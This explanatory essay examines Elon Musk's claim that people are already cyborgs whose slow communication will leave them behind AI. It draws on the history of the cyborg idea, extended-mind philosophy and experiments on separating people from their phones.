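# Are humans already cyborgs, and is human communication too slow to keep pace with AI?

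## The argument and where it comes from

Since 2016 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has argued that people who rely on phones and computers are already cyborgs, beings that combine an organism and a machine in one system. People put information out slowly, by talking or typing with their thumbs, while computers exchange it much faster. Musk therefore expects people to fall behind AI systems, even friendly ones. He proposes a faster connection between brain and machine, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to build one.

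Philosophers dispute whether a phone can be part of its user. Psychologists and engineers can measure how fast people and machines transmit information, but it is harder to settle whether the slower one is at a disadvantage, because that depends on what they need to exchange.

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People with phones and computers are already cyborgs.
2. The link between person and device is slow, above all on the output side, where information passes from the person to the machine.
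3. AI systems communicate and decide many orders of magnitude faster than people do (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).
4. So people will not keep pace with AI, even in a benign scenario, meaning a future in which AI systems are far more capable than people and mean them no harm.
5. So people should widen the link, with brain implants if need be.

A reader can reject premise 1 and still accept the rest, since the link is just as slow whether or not the phone is part of its user. The cyborg claim mainly supports premise 5. If people have already merged with their phones, an implant looks more like a better version of something they own than an unprecedented step.

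The weakest step in the argument is from the speeds in premises 2 and 3 to the falling behind in premise 4. It requires the assumption, which Musk rarely states, that how well people fare alongside AI depends on how many bits per second they exchange with it. That is not true of every unequal partnership. An airline passenger, for example, arrives at the same time as the pilot without telling the pilot anything during the flight.

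### Bits, rates and delays

Musk usually describes the problem as one of "bandwidth". In everyday speech that word covers two quantities that engineers distinguish, and people often use it to mean delay as well.

A **bit** is the information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as the result of a coin toss. Learning which of N equally likely outcomes happened gives log₂ N bits, so eight possibilities give three bits. The more the receiver expected an outcome, the less information it gives. An outcome with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, which approaches zero as p approaches one.

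The **information rate** is the number of bits per second that a sender conveys, counting only the differences that matter to the task. Suppose a waiter asks "red or white?" and the diner, equally likely to say either, takes two seconds to answer. The diner has conveyed one bit in two seconds, or half a bit per second. A standard digital telephone line would use 64,000 bits per second to carry the same voice, nearly all of them for pitch, accent and background noise that the waiter doesn't need.

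**Channel capacity** is the most bits per second that a link can carry. A 100-megabit broadband line has the same capacity at night, when everyone in the house is asleep and the information rate is close to zero.

**Latency** is the delay between a signal and the response to it. In an old house, hot water may take a minute to reach the shower and then come out at full force. A wider pipe would increase the flow but might not shorten the wait.

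A **brain-computer interface** is a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, or sends signals into the brain. KQED's *Elon Musk's Latest Startup Wants to Test Brain-Reading Sensors in Paralyzed Patients* describes how the first ones worked. When a person intended to move, electrodes picked up signals in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, and software translated them into instructions for a cursor or robotic arm. Someone with paralysed hands could then open an email by trying to move a mouse.

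### Two papers from 1960

Both parts of Musk's argument date from before he was born. The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from *Cyborgs and Space*, a 1960 article by Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, who worked together at Rockland State Hospital in New York. They suggested that engineers could adapt astronauts' bodies to space with devices that regulate the body automatically, instead of taking an Earth-like environment with them. They illustrated the idea with a rat that had a small pump under its skin, which released chemicals at a slow, controlled rate.

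Clynes and Kline wanted such devices to work without their wearer's attention, so that the astronaut would be free to explore and think. A heart pacemaker meets that standard, but a phone mostly doesn't, because it draws its user's attention all day. Premise 1 therefore relies on a looser sense of "cyborg". This sense is closer to the extended mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that things outside the skull, such as a notebook or a phone, can literally be parts of a person's mind. Philosophers still dispute how closely the person and the object must be coupled.

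The complaint about speed appeared in the same year, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who looked forward to people and computers thinking together in real time. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks like looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted to hand that work to a machine, but he saw that people and computers were badly matched. He wrote that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices", though with many channels active in parallel, while computers are very fast and do only a few things at a time.

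Licklider drew a different practical conclusion from Musk's. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought or typed, so he proposed that many people share it, with the machine serving others during each user's pauses. He also asked for better displays and for speech recognition. He saw the mismatch mainly as a problem of cost and convenience, and engineers could deal with much of it by rearranging the work without changing the human. He did not think the partnership would last forever. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and he expected the years before that to be exceptionally creative.

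### Musk's versions, 2016 to 2026

Musk made the case in public at the Code Conference, a technology conference in California, on June 1, 2016. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'* quotes him as saying "We're already a cyborg", because people have a partial digital version of themselves in their emails and social media, and a phone gives them "superpowers". He was already describing a communication bottleneck too. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016) quotes him calling people "I/O bound – particularly output bound", meaning limited by their input and especially their output. He proposed a digital layer above the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, that would work with it as the cortex works with the limbic system, his shorthand for the source of drives and emotions. Days later,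 ScienceAlert reported, he wrote on Twitter that a "neural lace", a mesh implanted in the brain, was what mattered for achieving "symbiosis with machines".

In that 2016 talk, Musk used the house cat to illustrate a gap in intelligence, with people so far below an advanced AI in ability that they would live as its pets. This is a different worry from slow communication, though Musk has conflated the two ever since. A faster link would not obviously close the gap, because a cat with a perfect data connection to its owner would still have a cat's brain. Musk's answer is that the added layer would do some of the thinking.

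Musk added numbers to the argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai on February 13, 2017. He said computers can communicate at "a trillion bits per second", against about 10 for a person speaking or typing, according to Dezeen. The organisers' account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), confirms that he emphasised the bandwidth between the brain and its "digital extension". Fortune (2017) reported his claim that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", the second being the risk that people have nothing left to offer. He was more careful about cyborgs this time, saying that people are cyborgs "to some degree", and he already used the phrase "digital tertiary layer" for phones and computers, as another ScienceAlert report shows.

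That phrase spread in 2018, when Musk spent much of a long conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan on AI. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he describes the best case as a merger in which AI becomes a "tertiary cognition layer". He also complained that "output got worse with thumbs", because people who once typed with ten fingers now used two, but he acknowledged that sending a photograph communicates far more than thumbs can. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he said in a television interview that he wanted symbiosis with AI partly so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise machine intelligence.

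Neuralink first showed its technology publicly on July 16, 2019. Musk told the audience that "even in a benign scenario, we will be left behind" and that a high-bandwidth interface would give people "the option of merging with AI", according to Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* (2019). The hardware was a set of up to 3,072 flexible electrodes that a surgical robot could place in the brain of a rat or monkey. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant* called the hardware an impressive technical development but the merger with AI "much more hype than an actual plan".

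Musk gave the fullest statement six weeks later in Shanghai, in a debate with Jack Ma, a co-founder of the internet company Alibaba. The transcript that Boreham and Ding published with *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* contains all five premises in a single answer. Musk said people are cyborgs because they are so well integrated with their devices that forgetting a phone is "like a missing limb". He said they take in far more information than they put out. To a fast computer, he argued, "a millisecond is an eternity", human speech would sound like whale song, and conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He concluded that even if the AI is benign, people "will just be too slow", and that other companies should join Neuralink in building better interfaces. Ma replied that people had invented the car and that it was stupid to race one, which disputed the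 importance of the machine's speed but not the speed itself.

Musk returned to the tree comparison in August 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that an AI communicating at terabits per second is "going to get bored waiting for you to spit out a few words". He also gave his lowest figure for people, less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is the unit of text, about four English characters, that a language model reads and writes. Musk was treating each token as one bit, but it usually carries more. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 could convey up to about 17 bits if every choice were equally likely. Real text is much more predictable than that, but someone who sent 20,000 tokens a day at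 five bits each would still average slightly more than one bit per second. Musk's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise, although the error is tiny compared with the difference between one bit and terabits per second.

Most recently, Musk repeated the argument on September 23, 2026, in an interview with the finance channel of Chinese state television. According to Securities Times' *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强*, he put the peak rate of human communication at roughly 100 bits per second and said this is too slow even if AI is friendly and willing to serve. He added that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people want.

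His figures have moved around a good deal over the decade:

| When | Human rate | Machine rate | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 10 bits per second, speaking or typing | 1 trillion bits per second | 100 billion times | Dezeen |
| August 2019 | A few hundred bits per second, at most a few thousand | About 1 trillion | Hundreds of millions to billions of times | Boreham and Ding |
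| August 2024 | Under 1 bit per second, averaged over 24 hours | Trillions | More than a trillion times | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2026 | About 100 bits per second at peak | Trillions | At least 10 billion times | Securities Times |

Some of this variation is expected, because a peak rate should differ from an average over a day that includes sleep. A larger problem is that the two columns count different things. Ten bits per second is an estimate of the information a person conveys, whereas a trillion bits per second is the amount of data a very fast link between machines can carry, useful or not. Measured by capacity, a voice on a digital telephone line runs at 64,000 bits per second, and the gap drops to a factor of about 16 million. That is still enormous, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of measure, and Musk has never used one consistently.

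### Four meanings of "keeping pace"

Premise 4 also depends on a phrase that can mean at least four things. Musk's house cat example helps distinguish them, since a house cat lives in its own benign scenario.

*Understanding* what AI does means following its actions and the reasons for them. A cat doesn't understand its owner in this sense, because it has no idea why the owner leaves every morning. Musk meant this kind of understanding when he asked in Shanghai whether a chimpanzee can really understand humans. People are limited partly by how fast they can read, which is a limit on input, and partly by whether they could grasp the explanation at any speed.

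*Steering* means being able to set an AI system's direction, change it or stop the system. This is Musk's "control problem". Steering may take very little information. An order to stop can be a single bit, and its success then depends on latency, which determines whether it arrives before the damage is done. But choosing the right moment to send it may take a great deal of understanding.

*Contributing* means adding something to the work that the AI would otherwise lack, as a cat does for a household by catching mice. Musk's "usefulness problem" and most fears about jobs concern whether humans can contribute. A slow partner still can if its knowledge is rare enough, but if a machine must wait an hour for each human suggestion, there is a reason to let it continue without them.

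One sense of keeping pace with AI is *getting what one wants* from it. A house cat does this well in its own setting, getting food and warmth from a household it doesn't understand. People could do something similar by delegating, which means giving an agent a goal and leaving the steps to it. Musk came close to conceding this in 2024, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans might serve as a "source of will" and that a benign AI might simply try to make the human limbic system happy. Delegation needs far less bandwidth than doing the work together, provided the agent correctly fills the gaps in its instructions. Someone who asks an assistant for the cheapest train that arrives before noon sends one short sentence and doesn't need to watch it compare the fares.

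## Philosophical arguments about whether a phone is part of its user

The claim that people are already cyborgs has at least three readings, and Musk's argument works with only one of them.

On the *tool reading*, the claim is that people use tools all the time and would struggle without them. Nobody disputes this, but it was just as true of a carpenter in 1700. It does little to support premise 5, because depending on a hammer gave the carpenter no reason to have one implanted.

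On the *extended-mind reading*, some devices are parts of their users' minds because they do work that would count as thinking if it happened in the head. The best-known defence is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

On the *regulation reading*, a cyborg is a body and a machine that regulate each other without the person's attention, the sense Clynes and Kline intended in 1960. A phone occasionally meets this definition. For example, some people with type 1 diabetes use a phone app that reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes.

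The choice of words affects what evidence people ask for. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of researchers' terms for human-machine hybrids, notes that a study of "cyborgs" prompts questions about whether living tissue tolerates the device, while a study of "joint cognition" prompts questions about coordination and recovery from errors.

Musk needs the extended-mind reading, because he described his "tertiary layer" to Axios as a layer "on your cognition". The regulation reading would support premise 5 well, but under it only a small minority of phone owners would be cyborgs.

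### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the shape turning or press a button to turn it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button (200 to select the button and 100 for the turn). They also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so pressing the button is part of their thinking.

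Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. The computation has the same structure when the player presses the button, and the only obvious difference is where it takes place. They argue that location can't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether location matters.

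Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something that people would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head.

The main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

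"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street, so he walks there. The two men have different beliefs only because their notebooks differ.

Not everything that someone could look up is part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

1. *Constant availability.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
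2. *Easy access.* He can get the information without difficulty.
3. *Automatic trust.* He accepts what he finds without checking it.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require past endorsement, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. They also didn't require the notebook to be available at all times, since Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, just as Otto can't read his notebook in the shower.

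Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone, but they extend their conclusion from Otto's beliefs to Otto himself, whom they describe as "a coupling of biological organism and external resources". If the resource is a phone, this description is very close to the definition of a cyborg.

### Contacts, web searches and chatbots

A phone does many things, so it makes sense to test its functions separately.

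A phone's contacts list meets the criteria about as well as Otto's notebook does. Most people look up a number without trying to remember it, the list is a few taps away, and nobody double-checks the number before calling. The owner typed in many of the entries or chose to save them. Phones also import contacts from email accounts automatically, and those entries fail the test of past endorsement. A flat battery is no worse an interruption than Otto being unable to use his notebook in the shower. If Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, a phone owner who can't recite their sister's number probably still has a belief about what it is.

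Web search is a harder case. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Such reliance and skill are no longer unusual. A person with a phone can search the web in seconds from almost anywhere, which nearly meets the criteria of constant availability and easy access. Trust varies with the subject. Someone may accept the first result for a shop's opening hours but compare several when looking up a symptom. A search usually fails the criterion of past endorsement because the searcher has never seen the page before.

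That failure matters because of an objection by the philosopher Robert Rupert. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he imagines Otto with a telephone and a directory enquiries service. Otto can easily reach the operator at any time, and he believes whatever number he is given. If constant availability, easy access and automatic trust were enough, Otto would already have a true belief about every listed stranger's phone number, which Rupert calls absurd. A search engine makes the problem far worse, since it would give its users beliefs about millions of pages they have never opened.

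Requiring past endorsement rules out the unwanted beliefs. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the requirement restores some of the special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to take away from the brain. Rupert concedes that they could accept this and still maintain that some parts of the mind are outside the head. He thinks it would then be more natural to say that the mind uses those external things as tools.

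A chatbot meets the conditions less easily. Heavy users may have one constantly available, although New Scientist reports that Clark worries about dependence on online services that a power cut or cyberattack could take away. Trust is a bigger difficulty. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, but chatbots make mistakes that sound confident, so a sensible user checks their answers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a chatbot used well fails the test of automatic trust, so that it is "consulted, not extended". By the same test, a careless user who believes everything a chatbot produces would have a more extended mind than a user who checks.

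A device can contain errors and still count as part of its user. Twin Otto's notebook contained an error, and on Clark and Chalmers's account, that error was a false belief of his own. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies theories of this kind to conversations with chatbots and treats some delusions as distributed between the person and the machine.

A chatbot also differs from a notebook in what it stores. The address Otto looked up was already in his notebook, but a chatbot composes an answer when someone asks and may compose a different one next time, so there is often no settled entry that the user could have believed beforehand. The chatbot fits the Tetris example better, as part of the process of working something out. It can also be compared to a person, since Clark and Chalmers allowed that in an unusually close couple, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs,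 and that an accountant or collaborator might play a similar role.

Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that applies even if users don't automatically trust the system. They warn that an AI system's ability to adapt creates risks that notebooks don't. Users may lose the skill the system extends, become dependent on the system, or be manipulated through it.

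### Clark's bolder claim

Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) comes closer to Musk's claim than the 1998 article does. Clark argued that people are cyborgs by nature, even without implants or electronics, because human brains are unusually good at making outside tools part of how they think. One of his examples is a person wearing a watch who is asked "Do you know the time?" and says yes before looking at it. The same person, asked whether they know what a rare word means, would probably say no and offer to look it up. Clark thought the watch was so well integrated that its wearer treated the time as something already known.

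Clark's view supports premise 1 but changes its significance. If watches and writing were enough to make people cyborgs, then phones did not cause the change, and people have been cyborgs for most of recorded history. Musk can still use Clark's view to argue that implants are not alien, but he can't use it to show that people are partway through a merger that began with the smartphone.

In 2025 Clark applied his view to chatbots in *Nature Communications*. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the article as arguing that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning careful habits about which mental work people hand over and how. This care is in tension with automatic trust, but perhaps the two are compatible if the care comes first. Someone could learn what a system is reliable for and then use it for that without checking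 every answer, just as people who are bad with names learn to distrust their memory for them.

Clark has also described this kind of extension as mostly still to come. He said in an interview, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, that people would get used to it "in the near future", as AI became more personalised.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) described Digital Andy, a chatbot that draws on philosophical material outside its language model, and considered whether the chatbot might itself be an extended system. If external resources can become parts of a person, a database might similarly be part of an AI system.

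### Being connected to a thing and having it as a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Andy Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with that thinker. They point out that the nerve cells leading into a muscle interact closely with it but are not part of it. By the same reasoning, they argue, relying on a phone, however heavily, would not make it part of its owner's mind.

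Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a phone is part of its user's mind depends on the kind of process inside the phone. They propose that thinking involves *underived content*, which means something without anyone having agreed on its meaning. The marks "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook have their meaning only because of the conventions of writing, whereas Inga's thought of a tree needs no convention. They also argue that brains follow psychological laws that tools do not, such as those for forming and recalling memories. They present this as a finding about present-day tools and accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the brain.

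Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, points out that a single cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think but is part of an animal that does. Likewise, he argues, a notebook or pencil need not think to be part of a thinking system. The question is what kind of connection makes something part of such a system rather than just a tool it uses, and the conditions in Otto's case were an attempt to answer it. Clark adds that even if only some objects are suited to being parts of minds, something must determine which mind they belong to, and it is hard to see what could do that except some form of coupling.

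This answers the charge of a simple fallacy. It does not refute Adams and Aizawa's own account of thinking, but some of their evidence is out of date. In their 2010 chapter, they supported the difference between brains and consumer electronics by observing that only brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and enable people to drive cars. Phones now do the first two, and computers drive taxis. Adams and Aizawa could reply that machines do these things by different means, which was their main point, but they can no longer cite the devices' inability to do them as evidence.

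Clark also conceded in his reply that he and Chalmers had claimed only that minds would extend in "fairly easily imaginable circumstances". They had left open whether any actual minds do, and how many. This matters for premise 1 because Musk's claim that people are "already" cyborgs goes beyond what Clark and Chalmers set out to prove in their 1998 article.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that Clark and Chalmers commit a fallacy, but they require more than tight coupling. The system as a whole must also take responsibility for what it means. A phone's owner does this only sometimes. People usually stand by a message they typed, but they blame the phone when autocorrect inserts an embarrassing word.

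Rupert agrees that thought relies heavily on tools and surroundings, a view known as *embedded cognition*, but denies that this makes them parts of the thinker. He points out that a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion. If the embedded view explains people's behaviour equally well, Rupert prefers it because it requires less revision of common sense and existing psychology. This is his main objection, and it does not depend on any theory of what thinking is made of.

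He also argues that memory inside the head and memory on paper are too different for one theory to explain both usefully. In a conversation, each speaker keeps a running mental model of what both have said. Someone who tried to keep that model in a notebook would have to write and leaf through pages between remarks, which would ruin the conversation.

Clark and Chalmers answered objections of this kind by admitting that Otto and Inga differ strikingly but calling the differences superficial. They argued that a broader concept of belief would explain more. Rupert replies that a broader concept is justified only if it explains results that the narrower one can't. Some later defenders of the extended mind, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, accept that tools work differently from brains but, as *Hallucinating with AI* explains, hold that tools can extend thought by complementing the brain.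 This better describes a phone, which stores thousands of numbers exactly and has little in common with human memory. But it gives up the likeness between notebook and memory that made Otto's case persuasive, so these philosophers need another reason to call the phone part of its user rather than just a very useful tool.

The dispute is difficult to settle by experiment because both sides predict much the same behaviour. Both expect someone who loses a phone to do worse at the tasks they used it for. Experiments that separate people from their phones can show how much people depend on them, but Clark and Rupert both accept this dependence.

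In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone, even though they may search the person's pockets without one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones had become so pervasive that a visitor from Mars might think them "an important feature of human anatomy". He was joking about how attached people are to their phones, and the Court did not decide that a phone is part of a person. Its ruling relied on the amount of private information phones contain.

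Still, the result resembles Clark and Chalmers's earlier suggestion that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* adds that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate the devices and services into which people extend their minds. If premise 1 is true, those companies have some control over parts of their customers' minds.

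### Where the slow link is

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reconcile. If a phone is part of its owner, the owner's thumbs carry signals between parts of the same person, and that person communicates with the outside world through the phone's radio, at millions of bits per second. Someone whose phone backs up 200 photographs overnight would be transmitting at network speed while asleep. If the phone is not part of its owner, people do communicate as slowly as Musk says, but premise 1 is false.

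The best way to repair the argument is to say that a bottleneck inside a system can limit the whole system. Musk seems to have something like this in mind, since in 2017 he described the slow link as the one between the brain and its "digital extension". Clark and Chalmers also considered a case of this kind, in which a woman named Lucy has a memory with only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of her brain. They say that Lucy may think less efficiently but still believes what she remembers. On their view, then, a person can have a slow connection between their parts and still be one person.

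Slow human input can limit how much a person gains from a faster phone. Suppose someone uses a phone to plan a holiday. The phone needs one second of computing and 50 bits of choices from the person, who supplies 10 bits per second, so the plan takes six seconds. Making the phone a thousand times faster would cut this to slightly more than five seconds, while making the link between person and phone ten times faster would cut it to one and a half. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, by which the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take.

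This makes premises 1 and 2 consistent, but the bottleneck limits only work that has to pass through it. A phone can back up photographs without any input from the user's thumbs. In Tetris, rotating a piece with the thumbs takes 300 milliseconds, while rotating it mentally takes 1,000, because the player has to enter very little and the machine responds quickly.

The repair also leaves premise 1 open to an objection based on Musk's own figures. Rupert quotes the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied teams navigating large ships and looked for a system's boundaries where interaction drops off steeply. By that standard, a link as slow as Musk describes is a good place to draw the boundary between person and phone, which weakens the claim that they form one system. Lucy's case partly answers this objection, but Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit her with a belief if she had to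 struggle to retrieve it and often failed.

The repair also changes what it would mean for people to be left behind. If the device is part of the person, that part may keep up with AI while only the brain lags. The danger is then that the brain will do a shrinking share of the person's thinking. Clark's own view allows for this. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him describing the organism as the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". A faster link between brain and device would not necessarily keep it the most active. If the device can do most of the thinking better than the brain can, a faster link might just make it easier to hand the work over.

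## Experiments on what people lose and gain with their devices

If forgetting a phone is "like a missing limb", as Musk has said, people without their phones should be distressed and do worse at tasks they normally manage. Some experiments have found this, but others have found that people do better when their phones are out of the way.

Several of these experiments concern *cognitive offloading*, which means using the body, an object or a device to reduce the mental effort a task requires. People offload when they write a shopping list, count on their fingers or set an alarm instead of watching the clock. Offloading is different from being partly machine. Someone who asks a friend to remind them of a birthday has offloaded the date, but the friend is still a separate person. A person with a pacemaker is partly machine in Clynes and Kline's sense but hasn't offloaded any thinking.

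### Taking the phone away

Clayton, Leshner and Almond (2015) came close to testing Musk's comparison four years before he made it in Shanghai. They measured the heart rate and blood pressure of 40 iPhone users during two word-search puzzles, one while they had their phone and one while they didn't. The researchers told participants they were taking the phone away because it was interfering with the blood pressure cuff's Bluetooth connection, according to Reason. They then rang the phone while participants could not answer it.

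Participants' heart rate and blood pressure rose, and they reported more anxiety. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that they also found fewer of the US states hidden in the puzzle. Clayton said in WHYY's *Smartphone-separation anxiety is real, study finds* that the readings returned to normal once people had their phones back.

The participants also rated statements such as "My iPhone is central to my identity". They felt the phone was a smaller part of themselves when they were separated from it. This does not fit Musk's comparison well, because many people who lose a limb continue to feel it as their own for years.

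The ringing makes the other results hard to interpret. As Reason pointed out, the interruption, rather than the separation, could have caused them. Someone who can't answer a ringing doorbell may also become tense, even though the doorbell isn't part of them. A clearer test would compare a silent phone in another room with a ringing phone that people could hold but not answer. Accounts of the procedure also differ. Medical Xpress reported that the researchers assigned the conditions at random, while Reason described the puzzle without the phone as the second one. If everyone did it second, tiredness might explain some of the drop in scores.

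Later results differ on whether separation from a phone makes people anxious. In two experiments by Hartanto and Yang (2016), separation increased anxiety, and the anxiety statistically accounted for worse performance at switching between tasks, suppressing automatic responses and holding information in mind. But *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition*, which studied high school classrooms, found no increase in anxiety when students were separated from their phones.

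### Leaving the phone on the desk

Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Drain*, tested almost the opposite idea, that people use up some of their attention resisting a nearby phone even if they never touch it. They told 520 students to silence their phones and randomly assigned each to leave the phone face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The students then solved sums while remembering a series of letters, which tests working memory, and completed visual patterns, which tests reasoning.

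Students whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. The difference was small, with the phone's location explaining about 1.4 percent of the variation in working memory scores. When the researchers asked students how often they had thought about their phones, the most common answer was "not at all", and 76 percent said the phone's location had made no difference to their performance.

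A second experiment, with 275 students, found the same pattern in working memory whether the phone was on or off, so notifications could not have caused it. Sustained attention, the ability to stay focused on one task, did not change. The effect appeared only in students with average or high dependence on their phones and did not vary with emotional attachment to them. The most dependent students benefited most from leaving their phones in another room, whereas they should have suffered most if a phone were like a limb.

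Ward's participants left their phones in the lobby with their other belongings and did not hear them after that, whereas Clayton's could hear theirs ringing. *Cellphone separation modulates the effects of working memory load* suggests that a phone may do the most harm when someone is thinking about it but cannot reach it. That would reconcile the two results, although the paper notes that researchers had not tested this idea.

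There may also be little to reconcile, because Ward's result has not held up well. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated Ward's second experiment with the same tasks and conditions and found that the phone's location did not affect performance on either task.

Three teams have since combined the results of many studies. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores normally vary between people:

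- Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, found an average loss of 0.14 across 22 studies. However, they included studies in which people used their phones, which can distract people in a more obvious way than a silent phone.
- Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, analysed six mental abilities separately. Only working memory suffered, and by less than the brain drain hypothesis predicts. Parry also warned that many of the studies were too small to be reliable.
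- Hartanto, Lua and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, covered 33 studies and 5,866 people, and counted only studies of a phone's presence. They found an average loss of 0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero.

On the working memory task that Ward used, Hartanto and colleagues found a loss of 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. But the pattern of results suggested that studies finding no effect were missing from the analysis. Correcting for this reduced the loss to 0.04, again indistinguishable from zero. People who depended more on their phones were no more affected than others.

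Ward told Scientific American that Parry's analysis supports the idea that phones interfere with working memory in particular. That is possible, but the corrected figure suggests that a silent phone on a desk impairs its owner's thinking very little, if at all.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Experiments that move a phone to another room for half an hour reveal little about the effects of having one all day. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32. The participants agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still make calls, send texts and go online with a computer.

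The researchers randomly assigned one group to start blocking the internet immediately and the other to start two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison until then. In the first group, daily phone use fell from 314 minutes to 161. Well-being rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale, while the waiting group rose only from 4.45 to 4.54. Mental health and sustained attention also improved in the first group. The researchers measured attention by asking people to press a key when they saw a city and not to press it when they saw a mountain. When the second group blocked the internet, its scores improved similarly.

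Across both groups, the average improvement was 0.45 for well-being, 0.56 for mental health and 0.23 for attention. Each figure is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the effects in the studies of phones on desks. Castelo and colleagues describe the gain in attention as about equal to reversing ten years of ageing. They also point out that the effect on depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants. That comparison makes the phone block look better than it should, because antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, while these participants knew which treatment they were getting and could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

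The attention result is less vulnerable to this problem, since people can't just report that they are better at the task. Practice doesn't explain it either, because the waiting group took the same test twice and did not improve as a group. But in the first two weeks, only 59 percent of people with the block improved at the attention task, compared with 46 percent of those waiting.

Many people found it hard to give up mobile internet. Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and only 119 kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days, even though 83 percent of the group said they were motivated to use their phones less. The main results include people who didn't comply but exclude the third of participants who didn't complete all the surveys. Those who completed them had better mental health and attention from the start, so the results may not apply to people who are struggling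 more.

People may not need to give up mobile internet completely to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial in which participants gave up their phones for a week, cut their use by an hour a day or carried on as usual. Both kinds of restriction increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the people who had only cut down had larger and more stable benefits.

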